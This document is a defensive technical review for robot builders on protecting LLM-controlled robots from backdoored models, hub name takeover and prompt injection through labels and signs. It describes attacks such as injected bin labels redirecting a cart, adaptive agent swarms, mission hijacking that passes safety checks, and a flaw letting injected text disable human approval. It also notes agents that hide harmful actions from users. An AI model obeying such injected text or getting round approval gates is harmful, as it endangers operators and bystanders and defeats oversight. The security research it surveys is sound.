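The last column can be calculated from precision and recall because both methods judged the same plans. These judges often objected to harmless steps that looked suspicious on their own, such as walking towards a bin. Altaweel and colleagues recommend either method for such models, but their overall results were better when the judge saw the whole plan, which also takes far fewer model calls. As with the laser-spoofing detector, a larger share of alarms would be false in actual use than in the tests.

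PROTEA's tests used inserted behaviour rather than plans from a planner infected with MuTRAP, so they don't show how well PROTEA would stop that backdoor. The judge also has to be a model the team trusts. The judge reads steps such as "grab" and "pour", so it can't detect a backdoored policy that receives a correct instruction but moves the arm badly.

### A loading rule for the packing cell

The safest arrangement is for the planner to choose from a local catalogue, never from the hub. Each entry has a number and a short description written by the team, such as "grasp small fittings". Software stores the real repository name and version, which the planner can't change. If nothing in the catalogue fits, the planner asks a person to find a new checkpoint.

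Strands Labs already provide parts of such a rule, and the builder has to add the rest:

| Check | What Strands provides or recommends | What the packing team should add |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Requests over the mesh may load models only from `nvidia`, `huggingface` and `lerobot` by default | Apply a list to local requests too, and remove unused names |
| Exact name | Repository addresses for GR00T must match exactly, so a lookalike ending fails | Match the full account and model name for every checkpoint |
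| Version | Advice to pin a known revision where the loader allows it | Store the full commit identifier and a hash of every file |
| Remote code | Blocked until the builder switches it on | Leave it off, or review the code and isolate it |
| Trial | Simulation is the default mode | Require a passed trial before using the real arm |
| Selection | Advice to load only from vetted organisations | Let a person approve each catalogue entry |

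The remote-code switch applies to every model that a process loads, for as long as the process runs. If the team turns it on in the morning for a checkpoint it has reviewed, and the planner loads another publisher's checkpoint through the same process in the afternoon, the second publisher's code can run without further approval. Strands Labs recommend setting the switch for one specific command. Using a separate process for each reviewed checkpoint would limit the switch's scope further. The organisation list still applies to mesh requests when the switch is on.

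The simulation trial should use the team's own fittings, trays and instructions. If the checkpoint completes 200 simulated grasps without a failure, the upper end of a 95% interval for its failure rate is about 1.8%. That figure applies only to situations like those in the trial, so it doesn't cover a trigger the trial never included or differences between the simulator and the real gripper.

### Deleted accounts and trusted names

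A hub usually identifies a model by its account and model name. If the publisher deletes the account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, the new owner can publish a different model under the same account and model name, and a robot that requests the old model will download the new one. An allowlist of organisations and an exact name check will both accept the replacement because the names haven't changed. Builders should find out whether their hub releases old names.

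If someone takes over a repository's name and uploads different files, a robot that downloads by name alone will load them. Pinning a full commit identifier prevents this, because the identifier depends on the files and their history. The new repository won't contain that commit, so the download fails and somebody can investigate. Pinning a label such as "main" or "v1.0" is not enough, since the new owner can create the same label. A local copy keeps the robot working if the original repository disappears.

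Siddiq and colleagues describe three other ways for malicious code to reach a user: a harmful copy of a good model, a hijacked account, and tampering during download or in the local cache. The checks handle them differently:

| Event | Organisation allowlist | Pinned commit and file hashes |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger publishes a harmful copy under another account | Stops it | Stop it |
| An attacker takes over a trusted account and uploads a new version | Lets it through | Stop it until the team updates |
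| Somebody registers a deleted account's name | Lets it through | Stop it |
| Somebody changes the files in the robot's cache | Lets it through | Hashes stop it, if software checks them at every load |
| A trusted publisher unknowingly trains on poisoned data | Lets it through | Let it through |
| The version was already malicious when the team pinned it | Lets it through if the account is trusted | Let it through |

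In the last two cases, the team has the exact files it approved, but those files are bad. Only the trial, a code review or limits on the arm's movements can reduce the harm.

Pinning also delays repairs and new skills. When a publisher fixes a dangerous fault, the arm keeps the old version until someone reviews and tests the new one. If the review of a new skill takes two days, people may have to pack the new fittings by hand during that time.

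## Filtering outside text and separating it from instructions

Pinned files and closed task lists keep most unapproved text away from the arm's planner. The cart can't work that way, because suppliers print new bin labels all the time and it has to read them. A builder can make this reading safer in four ways:

- a filter blocks suspicious text before it reaches the planner;
- markers tell the planner which text came from outside;
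- the planner itself is a model that its developer trained to resist injected instructions;
- a second, restricted model reads the text, and the planner never receives it.

### Pattern filters and judging models

Dorzhiev built a two-stage filter for his simulated two-zone robot. In the first stage, ordinary code looks for words and structures that are common in injected instructions. Text that matches nothing goes straight to the planner. The code blocks any text that names both zones and sends other suspicious text to the second stage, where a small language model classifies it as safe or malicious. If the model fails to answer, the filter blocks the text.

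The filter reduced the success rate of Dorzhiev's three label attacks from 83.5%, averaged over five models, to zero. But the filter's list already covered the patterns in these attacks, so the result shows that the filter works as designed but is little evidence of how it would handle attacks it wasn't designed for.

Dorzhiev therefore wrote 19 reworded attacks and ran each one 30 times, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the planner. The robot drove to the wrong zone in 58 of 570 runs, or 10.2%. Two of the texts account for all 58, with 30 and 28 successes. An attacker who finds either one can print it on every label and succeed nearly every time. The filter missed five of the 19 texts in total, but the planner didn't follow the other three.

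A list of patterns has this weakness because a sentence can be reworded to avoid everything on the list and keep its meaning, which is what the planner responds to. The judging model didn't help because the first stage passed both successful texts as clean, so the judge never saw them. Sending it every text would close that gap but require an extra model call per label. However, the judge was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama that had followed two of the three original label attacks every time, and injected text can target a judge as well as a planner.

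The filter's rule against naming both zones stopped at least 11 of the 14 blocked texts. That rule suits a robot with two possible destinations and labels that name only one. Shipping labels often name both an origin and a destination, so the rule would block them. The filter checks only labels and speech, so the descriptions from Dorzhiev's forged laser scans reached the system prompt unchecked.

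Ready-made judging models did worse in a test on software agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary command-line jobs and planted instructions in the files and outputs they would read. It compared defences using 20 attacks on tasks where agents had already proved vulnerable. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the injected text had influenced the agent's actions. Attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time with no defence and about 44% with either Llama Guard or Qwen Guard. Both guards are classifiers for harmful conversation, which an order to take a bin to dock 3 doesn't resemble.

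### Twenty harmless commands

Dorzhiev's filter raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

The test therefore can't rule out that the filter blocks about 140 of every 1,000 harmless texts. If each blocked label takes a minute to check, that is more than two hours of work per 1,000 labels. If one label in 1,000 is an attack, staff would clear about 140 false alarms for each real attack, and they would probably stop reading the blocked labels carefully.

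To bring the bound below 1%, a builder would need to test 299 harmless texts without a false alarm. The choice of texts matters as much as the number. Each of Dorzhiev's 20 commands named a single zone, so none could trigger the two-zone rule. A useful test for the packing cell would include real supplier labels, hazard notices, and harmless requests to disregard something, such as an old price.

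### Source labels and warnings

Delimiters show the planner where a piece of outside text begins and ends, and a source label records where it came from. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Spotlighting, a method that can also mark the outside text throughout or encode it, so that the model can recognise it at any point.

According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, this framework for personal agents puts boundary markers around outside text and labels the source as external. It also removes the special markers that some self-hosted models treat as the start of a new message, because outside text could otherwise use them to forge a message from the system or the user. This stops some attacks that use such markers but wouldn't stop all of them, since Dorzhiev's spoken version worked even with its markers garbled. OpenClaw also tells users to keep tool restrictions, approvals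 and sandboxing in place.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three defences of this kind with the two guard models on their 20 attacks:

| Defence | Attack success, average |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard or Qwen Guard | About 44% |
| Paraphrasing outside text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Delimiters that name the source | 25.7% |
| Written warning against injected instructions | 14.3% |

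Delimiters helped all five models tested. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on two of them, presumably because a clear paraphrase preserves the order. Ye and colleagues had more success with rewording, but they specifically removed the imitated user style, which a general paraphrase may leave in.

The effect on task completion depended heavily on the model. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but only 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini. The written warning lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma and raised it by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, probably because that model stopped leaving its task to follow injected orders. Builders therefore need to measure the effect on the model the robot will use.

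The good results for delimiters are hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely on the style of a text and hardly at all on its tags. One likely reason is that the 20 attacks came from fixed templates that nobody rewrote to overcome the delimiters. An attacker who knows that the robot uses source labels can choose a style to counter them, so the 25.7% is probably optimistic.

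Delimiters also have a limitation specific to robots. Software can put markers around a transcript but not around the words inside a photograph. If the planner receives the camera image directly, a source label can only apply to the whole picture, including the shelf, floor and people that the planner must treat as real. Telling a robot to distrust outside text can also make it ignore information it needs, such as warnings about real hazards, as Steinberg and Gal found.

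### Models trained to resist injection

Developers also train models to continue the user's task when a document or web page contains other instructions. This adds no delay, and the robot can still read every sign. The results vary greatly with how hard the attacker tries.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates between 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it in its final answer to the user. An attacker who wants a robot cart to drive off with a bin doesn't need the cart to hide anything, so a robot could fail more often than these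 figures suggest.

Gray Swan then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models and ran them on newer ones. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against that model in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

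A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new model. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used a group of AI agents that rewrote the injected text after each failure, making up to 320 attempts per scenario. They switched off the separate filters around the Gemini models to test the models alone. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the model resisted their strongest attacker.

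| Model | Held out for 150 attempts | Held out for the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Fixed attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9.2% of cases, while the adaptive attacker in this test succeeded in 94% of scenarios. The tests differ in their goals, number of attempts and possibly the filters around the model, but the gap is so large that a low score on fixed attacks can't replace a test with an adaptive attacker. The attacker's ability also mattered. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 87% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of Argon. A model can therefore become easier to attack after its release, as attackers get better models.

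Anthropic's card also includes an adaptive test, limited to coding agents. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, which it had already practised on against earlier Claude models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 scenarios had at least one success. When separate probes checked tool results for injected instructions before the model acted on them, these figures fell to 2.05% and 18. A detector built for prompt injection evidently does much better than a guard built for conversation, though the tests aren't comparable in detail.

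Without probes, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts and 7 of 40 scenarios. Sonnet 5 ranks below Fable in Anthropic's range, so the most capable model is not always the most resistant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that Gray Swan also tested with Shade, advises caution in comparing results between companies because the attacker trained against Claude models.

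In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, a predecessor of its current models, the Sol version had a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for instructions in material that the agent reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Instructions on the cart's bin labels are of the second kind, so builders need to look for tests of indirect injection in particular.

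### From software agents to robots

None of these tests involved a robot, and the differences don't all point the same way.

**An injected order may look harmless.** Many tests use obviously harmful goals, such as stealing passwords. Kurakin and colleagues instead used harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. These are closer to the likely attacks on a packing cell, so the study's low resistance figures are more relevant.

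**The text may arrive as an image.** On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, Fable 5.1's failure rate after 15 attempts was 0.0% for agents that call tools, 0.3% for coding agents and 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Of the three, the screenshot agents are the most like a robot with a camera. The scenarios differ in other ways, so the images may not be the cause of the higher rate, but a builder shouldn't assume that resistance to injected text in a web page carries over to a printed sign. Signs are less likely to work as attacks from a distance or at a steep angle, as in Ling and colleagues' vehicle tests.

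An attacker may get fewer attempts in a warehouse, because putting 320 different stickers on a bin will attract attention. But if the robot uses a model that anyone can rent, the attacker can test 320 texts at home and bring only the best one. That text may work less well in the warehouse, since the attacker probably doesn't know the robot's exact prompt.

**The robot may run a small model.** A robot that has to work without a network connection often carries its own planner, and small models are bad at resisting injected instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on instructions injected into technical documents. Three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters followed them 84–90% of the time, GPT-4o 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 10.7%. A builder therefore can't use Anthropic's figures to judge how well a 7-billion-parameter model on the cart would resist injection.

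**The software around the model affects whether an attack works.** Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded in their own test software, using the same models inside two commercial coding agents. Only 22.4% worked again. Some drop would be expected because the attacks were chosen for having succeeded, but the result is a reason not to apply a success rate from a coding agent to a robot with different prompts and tools.

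Completing the user's task doesn't show that the planner resisted injected instructions, either. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but injected instructions influenced its actions in 26.3%. It often treated the injected instruction as another step in the task. A robot cart could deliver the right bin after taking an unauthorised detour.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that builders should not rely on training alone. Given the 66% result, this seems right even for the best model they tested.

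### A combined defence on a physical robot

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, combined several defences and tried them on a real machine. GPT-4o received a camera image, a picture of the laser readings and a written instruction, and had to steer a robot to a coloured target. The defence had three parts:

- The system prompt warned that the instruction might come from an attacker. The model also had to describe what it perceived and state whether the instruction was an attack.
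- A database returned the previous commands and their results to the model at each step.
- A fixed rule rejected any forward movement that would leave less than a set distance to an obstacle. The model then had up to three more tries before the mission ended.

The attacks replaced some of the written instructions. Overt attacks told the robot to do something obviously dangerous, such as driving into an obstacle, and goal hijacking gave it a plausible reason to avoid its target. Both are direct injection because they use the operator's channel.

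| Attack | Exploration score on the real robot: undefended, defended | Time per decision on the real robot | Time per decision in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.36, 0.50 | 6.31 s, 6.37 s | 5.60 s, 6.61 s |
| Goal hijacking | 0.25, 0.32 | 6.43 s, 6.49 s | 5.56 s, 7.14 s |

The exploration score gives partial credit for unfinished trials, so it is not a success rate. A completed trial counts as 1, but a trial that runs out of time earns up to 0.6 and an interrupted one up to 0.3, depending on the number of steps. A robot that ran out of time in every trial could score 0.6 without ever reaching the target. The scores of 0.50 and 0.32 therefore show an improvement, but they don't measure how often the robot finished its job.

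The model's own judgement contributed less than one might infer from the scores. In simulation with the defence on, it recognised only 30% of overt attacks and 32% of goal hijacking, though more than 90% of its alarms were correct. The database and the movement rule may explain much of the gain, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the parts separately in this experiment. The movement rule would do little against goal hijacking, because a robot can avoid its target without hitting anything.

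The defence added about 1% to the decision time on the real robot and 18–28% in simulation, with no clear explanation for the difference. Both are small additions to the six seconds the model already took. The paper's headline improvement of 325% in simulated rooms deserves less weight because it averages relative changes, some of which start from values close to zero. In the room with moving obstacles, attack detection rose from 0.02 to 0.44, an increase of 2,100%.

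The physical trials used one fixed layout and delivered the attacks as typed text. They give some evidence that a layered defence can work outside a simulator, but they didn't test attacks written on a sign in front of the camera.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

Instead of asking the planner to resist outside text, the builder can withhold it. CaMeL, a design for software agents published in 2025, does this with two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how the parts fit together, and the same steps would work for the cart:

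1. The planner receives only the operator's order. It writes a short program that tells the cart to photograph the shelf, find out which of bins A, B and C holds the brass fittings, pick up that bin and take it to the packing cell.
2. The program passes the photograph to a second model, the reader, which has no tools.
3. The reader may return only A, B or C. Software rejects any other answer and stops the cart.
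4. Software stores the answer with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, software checks these records against a policy, which can enforce the rule that a label may select a bin but not set a destination.

A label with an injected order can still mislead the reader, but a choice among three answers carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, per reading. A 100-character free-text summary using only letters and spaces could carry up to 475 bits, enough for almost any order. The reader can't relay a command to drive to dock 3, because none of its three answers means that. The planner has already finished the program, which never treats an answer as an instruction.

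The reader can still name the wrong bin. If the fittings are in bin A but a false label leads the reader to answer B, the answer has the right format and the cart picks up bin B. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case with email. Injected text in a message can't change the subject or body that the planner has fixed, but the recipient's address comes from the untrusted message and stays marked as untrusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that if an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker may still get it to leak data in a plausible email.

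A short list of answers also lets a robot's builder work through every outcome beforehand, which no one could do for every sentence a planner might read. If bins A and B hold fittings and bin C holds solvent, mistakenly choosing A or B wastes a few minutes, but mistakenly choosing C may be dangerous. The builder can then require a barcode scan or a weight check before the cart lifts bin C.

The guarantee depends on the narrow answer. OpenClaw also recommends a reader without tools, but its reader passes a summary to the main agent. This stops some attacks, since the reader can't act and may leave out the injected instruction. But the reader may instead repeat the instruction in its summary, where the main agent reads it as another agent's work.

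Robots complicate the design in two ways. First, a planner that writes its whole program in advance can't respond to a blocked aisle unless the program already has a branch for one. The builder can let it replan, but should then give it only fixed values such as "aisle blocked: yes", not the photograph. Second, the policy that moves the arm still needs the camera image. Text in that image can't reach the planner, but the restricted reader doesn't protect the policy from it.

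### A robot that has to understand unfamiliar signs

Suppose the cart meets a handwritten notice that the floor ahead is wet and that traffic should use the east door. Nobody planned for this notice, and the robot would do well to understand it. The defences would handle it differently, and the table lists pattern filters and judging models separately:

| Defence | Protection | Delay | Effect on the unfamiliar sign |
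|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Good against known attacks, poor against new wording | Almost none | May block the notice because it gives a direction |
| Judging model | Varies widely, better if built for injection | One more model call per text | May block it, and can itself be misled |
| Source labels and warnings | Substantial against fixed attacks, uncertain against adaptive ones | Very little | The planner can read it, but may distrust it |
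| Trained model | From almost none to fairly good, depending on the model and attacker | None | The planner can read and use it |
| Restricted reader | Blocks new commands, but allows a wrong choice from the list | One more model call per text, though the planner may need fewer | Loses anything that isn't on the list |

The builder can reduce the problem in the last row by letting the reader choose from a few general answers, such as "nothing relevant", "slow down", "route blocked" and "ask a person". A choice among four answers carries two bits. The cart would then slow down or wait at the wet floor while an operator looks at the photograph and chooses the east door. The cart loses some time, but the notice alone can't send it through a door.

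That is a reasonable trade for the packing cell, where most labels fit a short list and staff are nearby. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar hospital might come across a new sign at every corner, and calling a person each time would defeat its purpose. Its planner has to read text that isn't on a preset list, so its builder should pick a model that does well against adaptive attacks, add source labels where the text is separate from the image, and test both on printed signs. Some injected orders will still get through, so the limits on where the robot can drive and what it can unlock have to hold when that happens.

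## Limiting what a misled agent can do

A planner that has accepted an injected order still depends on other software to carry it out. In the simulated kitchen where Nagaraja and colleagues tested LLaMAR, that software did little to stop the attack. Averaged over their five framings, the share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed was 0.02 lower than the share that the planner attempted. The simulator refused only one injected action, because the robot wasn't in a position to perform it.

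A builder can put controls between the planner's request and the robot's movement. These controls only have to stop actions that the job doesn't call for, so they don't need to recognise injected text.

### Fewer tools for each job

Strands Labs call limiting the agent's tools the single most effective protection against prompt injection. An agent can't call a tool it doesn't have, whatever a label tells it. Strands offers more than a dozen tools, and the packing arm needs very few of them:

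| Tool | What it can do | For the packing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, in real mode | Moves the arm | Keep |
| Mesh tool | Sends commands to other robots | Remove if the cart always makes the requests |
| Serial tool | Writes to any serial port that the process can see | Remove |
| LeRobot bridge | Calls any part of the LeRobot library | Remove |
| ROS 2 bridge | Reads from and commands other ROS 2 machines | Remove |
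| Calibration tool | Restores the files that link joint commands to real positions | Leave to a person |

Removing only the most obvious tool may achieve little. An agent without the mesh tool could still command a second robot through the ROS 2 bridge, if that robot accepts commands from it. Access to calibration is a less obvious risk. A swapped calibration file can make a correct command move the arm to the wrong place.

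Limiting an agent's tools also can't help when the job requires the dangerous tool. A packing arm has to move, so other software has to check how and where it moves.

### The Strands approval gate

The Strands mesh tool asks a person before it sends a physical command to another robot. By default, this covers plain-language requests, structured commands, broadcasts, stops and emergency stops. Strands Labs add remote procedure calls, which run a named function on another device. A request goes through these steps:

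1. The planner calls the tool and fills in its arguments, such as the receiving robot and the command.
2. The tool raises an interrupt. As Strands Agents explain, this stops the agent's loop and returns control to the user.
3. The operator answers. Only "y", "yes", "approve" and "approved" count as consent. Any other answer, including an empty one, is a refusal.
4. The agent resumes where it stopped, and the tool either sends the command or drops it.

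The operator's answer never passes through the tool's arguments, because the planner writes those arguments and injected text can influence all of them, including any field marked "approved". AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes such a flaw in a separate Strands package, where the model, and therefore injected text, could switch off human approval by changing a setting.

When a script calls one of these actions outside an agent loop, the tool cannot prompt an operator, so it rejects the call. The script can still list the other robots. If an agent is running but the operator has left the screen, the agent waits for a response.

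A builder can extend the confirmation gate to telemetry reads, limit it to certain actions, or turn it off. With the gate off, the planner can send every physical command without confirmation, and the software logs only one warning. An environment variable controls this setting, so the agent shouldn't have another tool that can edit the robot's start-up files.

Strands Labs describe an approval gate only for the mesh tool, so their claim that an injected agent can't drive any physical command without approval is too broad. For a robot's own motors and the serial tool, they recommend a physical emergency stop, keeping people out of the workspace, and trying new tasks in simulation. A misled cart could therefore drive itself to the wrong dock without anyone being asked to approve it. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a general handler that could cover these tools too. It requests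 approval before a tool call unless the tool is on an allowed list or counts as trusted.

The mesh tool also limits each agent to three emergency stops, ten broadcasts and thirty direct requests a minute. Thirty requests a minute is far more than a packing cell needs, and a single bad command can still do damage. Rate limits are more useful against a planner that floods its teammates or repeats an order until one of them accepts it.

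A refused request doesn't count towards the limit, so an operator who keeps refusing can still send a real emergency stop. But the limit therefore doesn't cap the number of prompts, and a misled planner can keep sending requests until the operator gives in.

### Approval fatigue and delay

Suppose the cart and the arm exchange four requests per order, and the cell packs 30 orders an hour. The operator then gets 120 approval prompts an hour, which take 20 minutes to answer at ten seconds each. If one request in 2,000 comes from injected text, the operator will approve genuine requests for an average of nearly 17 hours, or about two shifts, between attacks. Few people would still read each prompt carefully by then. Neither Strands Labs nor the designers of the other approval systems described here measured how quickly attention declines, so a builder should test this with the staff who will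 answer the prompts.

An operator who marks a tool as allowed or trusted sees fewer approval prompts, but may miss the ones that matter. If the operator trusts all plain-language requests, the next one could contain any instruction and would not need approval. It is safer to exempt only a narrow typed command, such as holding the tray for up to 30 seconds during an open order.

Approval also adds delay. If someone needs ten seconds to approve a 20-second hold, the whole action takes 30 seconds, and a load that is already slipping can't wait for an answer. The interrupt only holds back the next command, so a movement already under way needs its own time limit or stop.

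Both problems are smaller if the operator approves the whole job at the start and software asks again only when the planner attempts something outside that job. For this to work, the approval must specify exactly what the job includes.

### Safe movements in a hijacked mission

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that the station has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The robot can drive there without hitting anything or going too fast, so a safety check may approve every movement even though the operator authorised only Station 101.

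They call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. A plan *P* counts as a successful attack when

executable(*P*) × safe(*P*) × (1 − authorised(*P*)) = 1,

where each term is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it doesn't. A plan is authorised only if every action in it is, so one extra photograph in a private office is enough.

AuthGuard-R checks authorisation and safety separately:

1. The operator's request becomes a set of fixed fields, including the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms them and signs the result with a cryptographic key.
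2. The planner proposes an action.
3. Software converts the proposal into matching fields and labels each value with its source, such as the operator, a camera or the model. It rejects a proposal with missing or ambiguous fields.
4. One gate compares the action with the signed mission, and another checks whether it is physically safe.
5. The controller acts only if both gates accept.

Text read by the camera can lead the planner to treat a corridor as blocked, but it can't replace the signed destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the robot stops and asks the operator, who signs a new mission. Asking delays the robot even when the closure notice is true, but a false notice can do little more than cause a similar delay.

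Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions by hand. A safety check alone accepted all eleven, and the two gates together accepted none. The first result was inevitable because they chose actions that would pass the safety check. It illustrates that unauthorised actions can pass such a check, but doesn't show how often they do.

They then gave two planners injected text and counted the trials in which the planner changed the mission. Some attacks used fixed text, while in others a second copy of the planner's model rewrote the text after seeing the planner's response.

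| Planner and attack | Planner changed the mission | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners differed widely, but the gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. With the fixed texts, every attempt to change Haiku's destination, region or tools failed, but it picked the wrong object in all ten trials that targeted its choice of object. This weakness is worrying for a cart that chooses bins by their labels.

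The perfect score doesn't show whether the gate would block forbidden tools, because neither planner tried to use one in the live trials. In an early run, the gate accepted an injected order to return to base because the mission lacked a rule allowing this only when the battery was low. The gate rejected the same action after Chepuri and Srivastava added the rule, but a signed mission still excludes only what its writers thought to rule out.

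The evidence on usefulness is limited. The gates accepted all seven legitimate actions in the hand-written test, but with so small a sample, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-rejection rate is about 35%. The tests used symbolic actions, without a simulator or a robot. The paper gives a formula for the added delay but no measurements.

If the authorisation software crashes, the controller must not fall back on the planner's raw request. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest keeping a short list of emergency actions available, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip and calling for help.

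### Stricter rules near people

A signed mission may allow a robot arm to sweep across a table, but the sweep is riskier when someone is leaning over the table. *When Agents Control Robots* (Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea, 2026) proposes a policy model that adjusts its response to such risks. The model follows the zero-trust approach, in which software checks every request, even one from a known agent inside the system. It has 25 kinds of rule, covering agents' identities, the information they receive, their tools, the trust between them and their behaviour over time.

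Each tool call gets a physical impact tier:

| Tier | What a wrong action could do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing physical | Allow and log |
| 1 | Something fully reversible | Allow and log |
| 2 | Something reversible with effort, at minor risk | Allow if the agent's trust score is high enough, otherwise ask a person |
| 3 | Damage equipment or cause minor harm | Ask a person, and refuse if nobody answers in time |
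| 4 | Cause serious injury or damage infrastructure | Refuse without prior approval from two people |

The tier comes from a simple formula:

tier = max(tier of the tool, tier of the requested values, tier of the situation).

Closing the gripper in an empty cell might be tier 1, while moving the arm beside a person is tier 3. Because the formula takes the highest value, a report that the surroundings are safe can't lower a tool below its own tier. The model also checks sequences of moves, since several permitted moves can together cause a collision.

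Ranathunga and colleagues mapped this model onto Cobot-Claw, a system in which four language-model agents control a UR3e, a small industrial arm. They tested whether two language models would slow the arm down near a hazard without being made to. The task was the same sweeping movement in every run, and the prompt didn't mention speed. It described an empty workspace, a fragile glass object under the arm's path, or a person half a metre from the base. They ran each situation ten times with each model, which gave 60 traces.

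| Situation | Gemma 4, mean speed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty workspace | 0.50 rad/s | 0.42 rad/s |
| Fragile object | 0.50 rad/s | 0.17 rad/s |
| Person nearby | 0.50 rad/s | 0.21 rad/s |

With the arm stretched out half a metre, rotating the base at 0.5 rad/s moves the tip at 25 cm/s. Gemma moved the arm at this speed whether or not the prompt mentioned a person. Claude slowed down, but the speed it chose beside the person varied from 0.15 to 0.30 rad/s between identical runs.

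Ranathunga and colleagues also criticise Claude for moving more slowly over the glass than near the person. Their tiers call for the opposite order, but Claude's choice isn't obviously unreasonable, since the glass was directly below the arm's path. The twofold variation is the stronger argument for a speed limit in software.

The 60 traces contained no attacks and didn't test the policy model, which doesn't yet exist as running software. Its coverage of attacks has only been analyzed on paper. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a builder can't leave the arm's speed to either of these planners.

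### Checks that share the planner's false information

An action check can apply its rules correctly and still approve the wrong movement if the data it checks is false. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot whose localisation software reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103. The signature is valid and the reported room matches the mission, so the authorisation gate lets the robot unload in the wrong room.

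The impact tiers have the same weakness. If the camera software misses the person beside the arm, the workspace counts as empty and the movement may stay in tier 1. A forged range reading that hides an obstacle from the planner will also hide it from a safety check that reads the same data. The judge in PROTEA also works from a model's description of the room.

The check therefore needs both separate software and at least one source of information that someone attacking the planner can't easily reach, such as a pressure mat beside the arm or a sensor in the fixture. Some limits, such as a speed limit in the motor controller, need no information about the surroundings, so they hold even when every camera is wrong.

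Fixed limits of this kind slow every job. If the packing arm never exceeded 0.15 rad/s, each sweep would take more than three times as long as at 0.5 rad/s. A builder might accept the slower speed for an arm that shares a table with people, and fence off a faster arm.

### Finished jobs can hide an attack

A check at the end of a job can be equally misleading. Nagaraja and colleagues classified 10 of their 80 single-robot runs in the main strategy tests (12.5%) and 13 of 30 multi-robot runs (43%) as completing both the real task and the injected one. Breaking one of the two target objects was evidently enough to count as completing the injected task. The food was in the fridge at the end of all these runs, so a monitor that looked only for the food would have reported success.

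A team can finish both tasks more easily because one robot can continue the real task while another follows the injected order. But the two percentages aren't quite comparable, because all the multi-robot runs used the false contamination notice, whereas the single-robot runs mixed five framings and two goals. With the contamination notice and the same goal, a single robot finished its real task in only two of ten runs, so it finished both tasks in at most 20%.

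When only the third robot in a team saw the notice, the team put away all the food in four of five runs, compared with two of five without an attack. It also carried out injected actions in all four of those runs. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the other two robots did more to make up for their teammate. With only five runs per condition, the improvement could be chance, but a manager who tracked only completed orders would have had no reason to investigate.

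They propose monitoring three other things:

- physical actions that the task doesn't call for;
- the robot whose input led to each action;
- stated reasons that mention a threat the robot hasn't observed itself.

In their tests, such reasons appeared up to 20 steps before the injected action. That could give an operator time to intervene, but the researchers haven't built or tested the monitor. A planner may also give no reason, or a false one, so software should still compare its actions with the signed mission.

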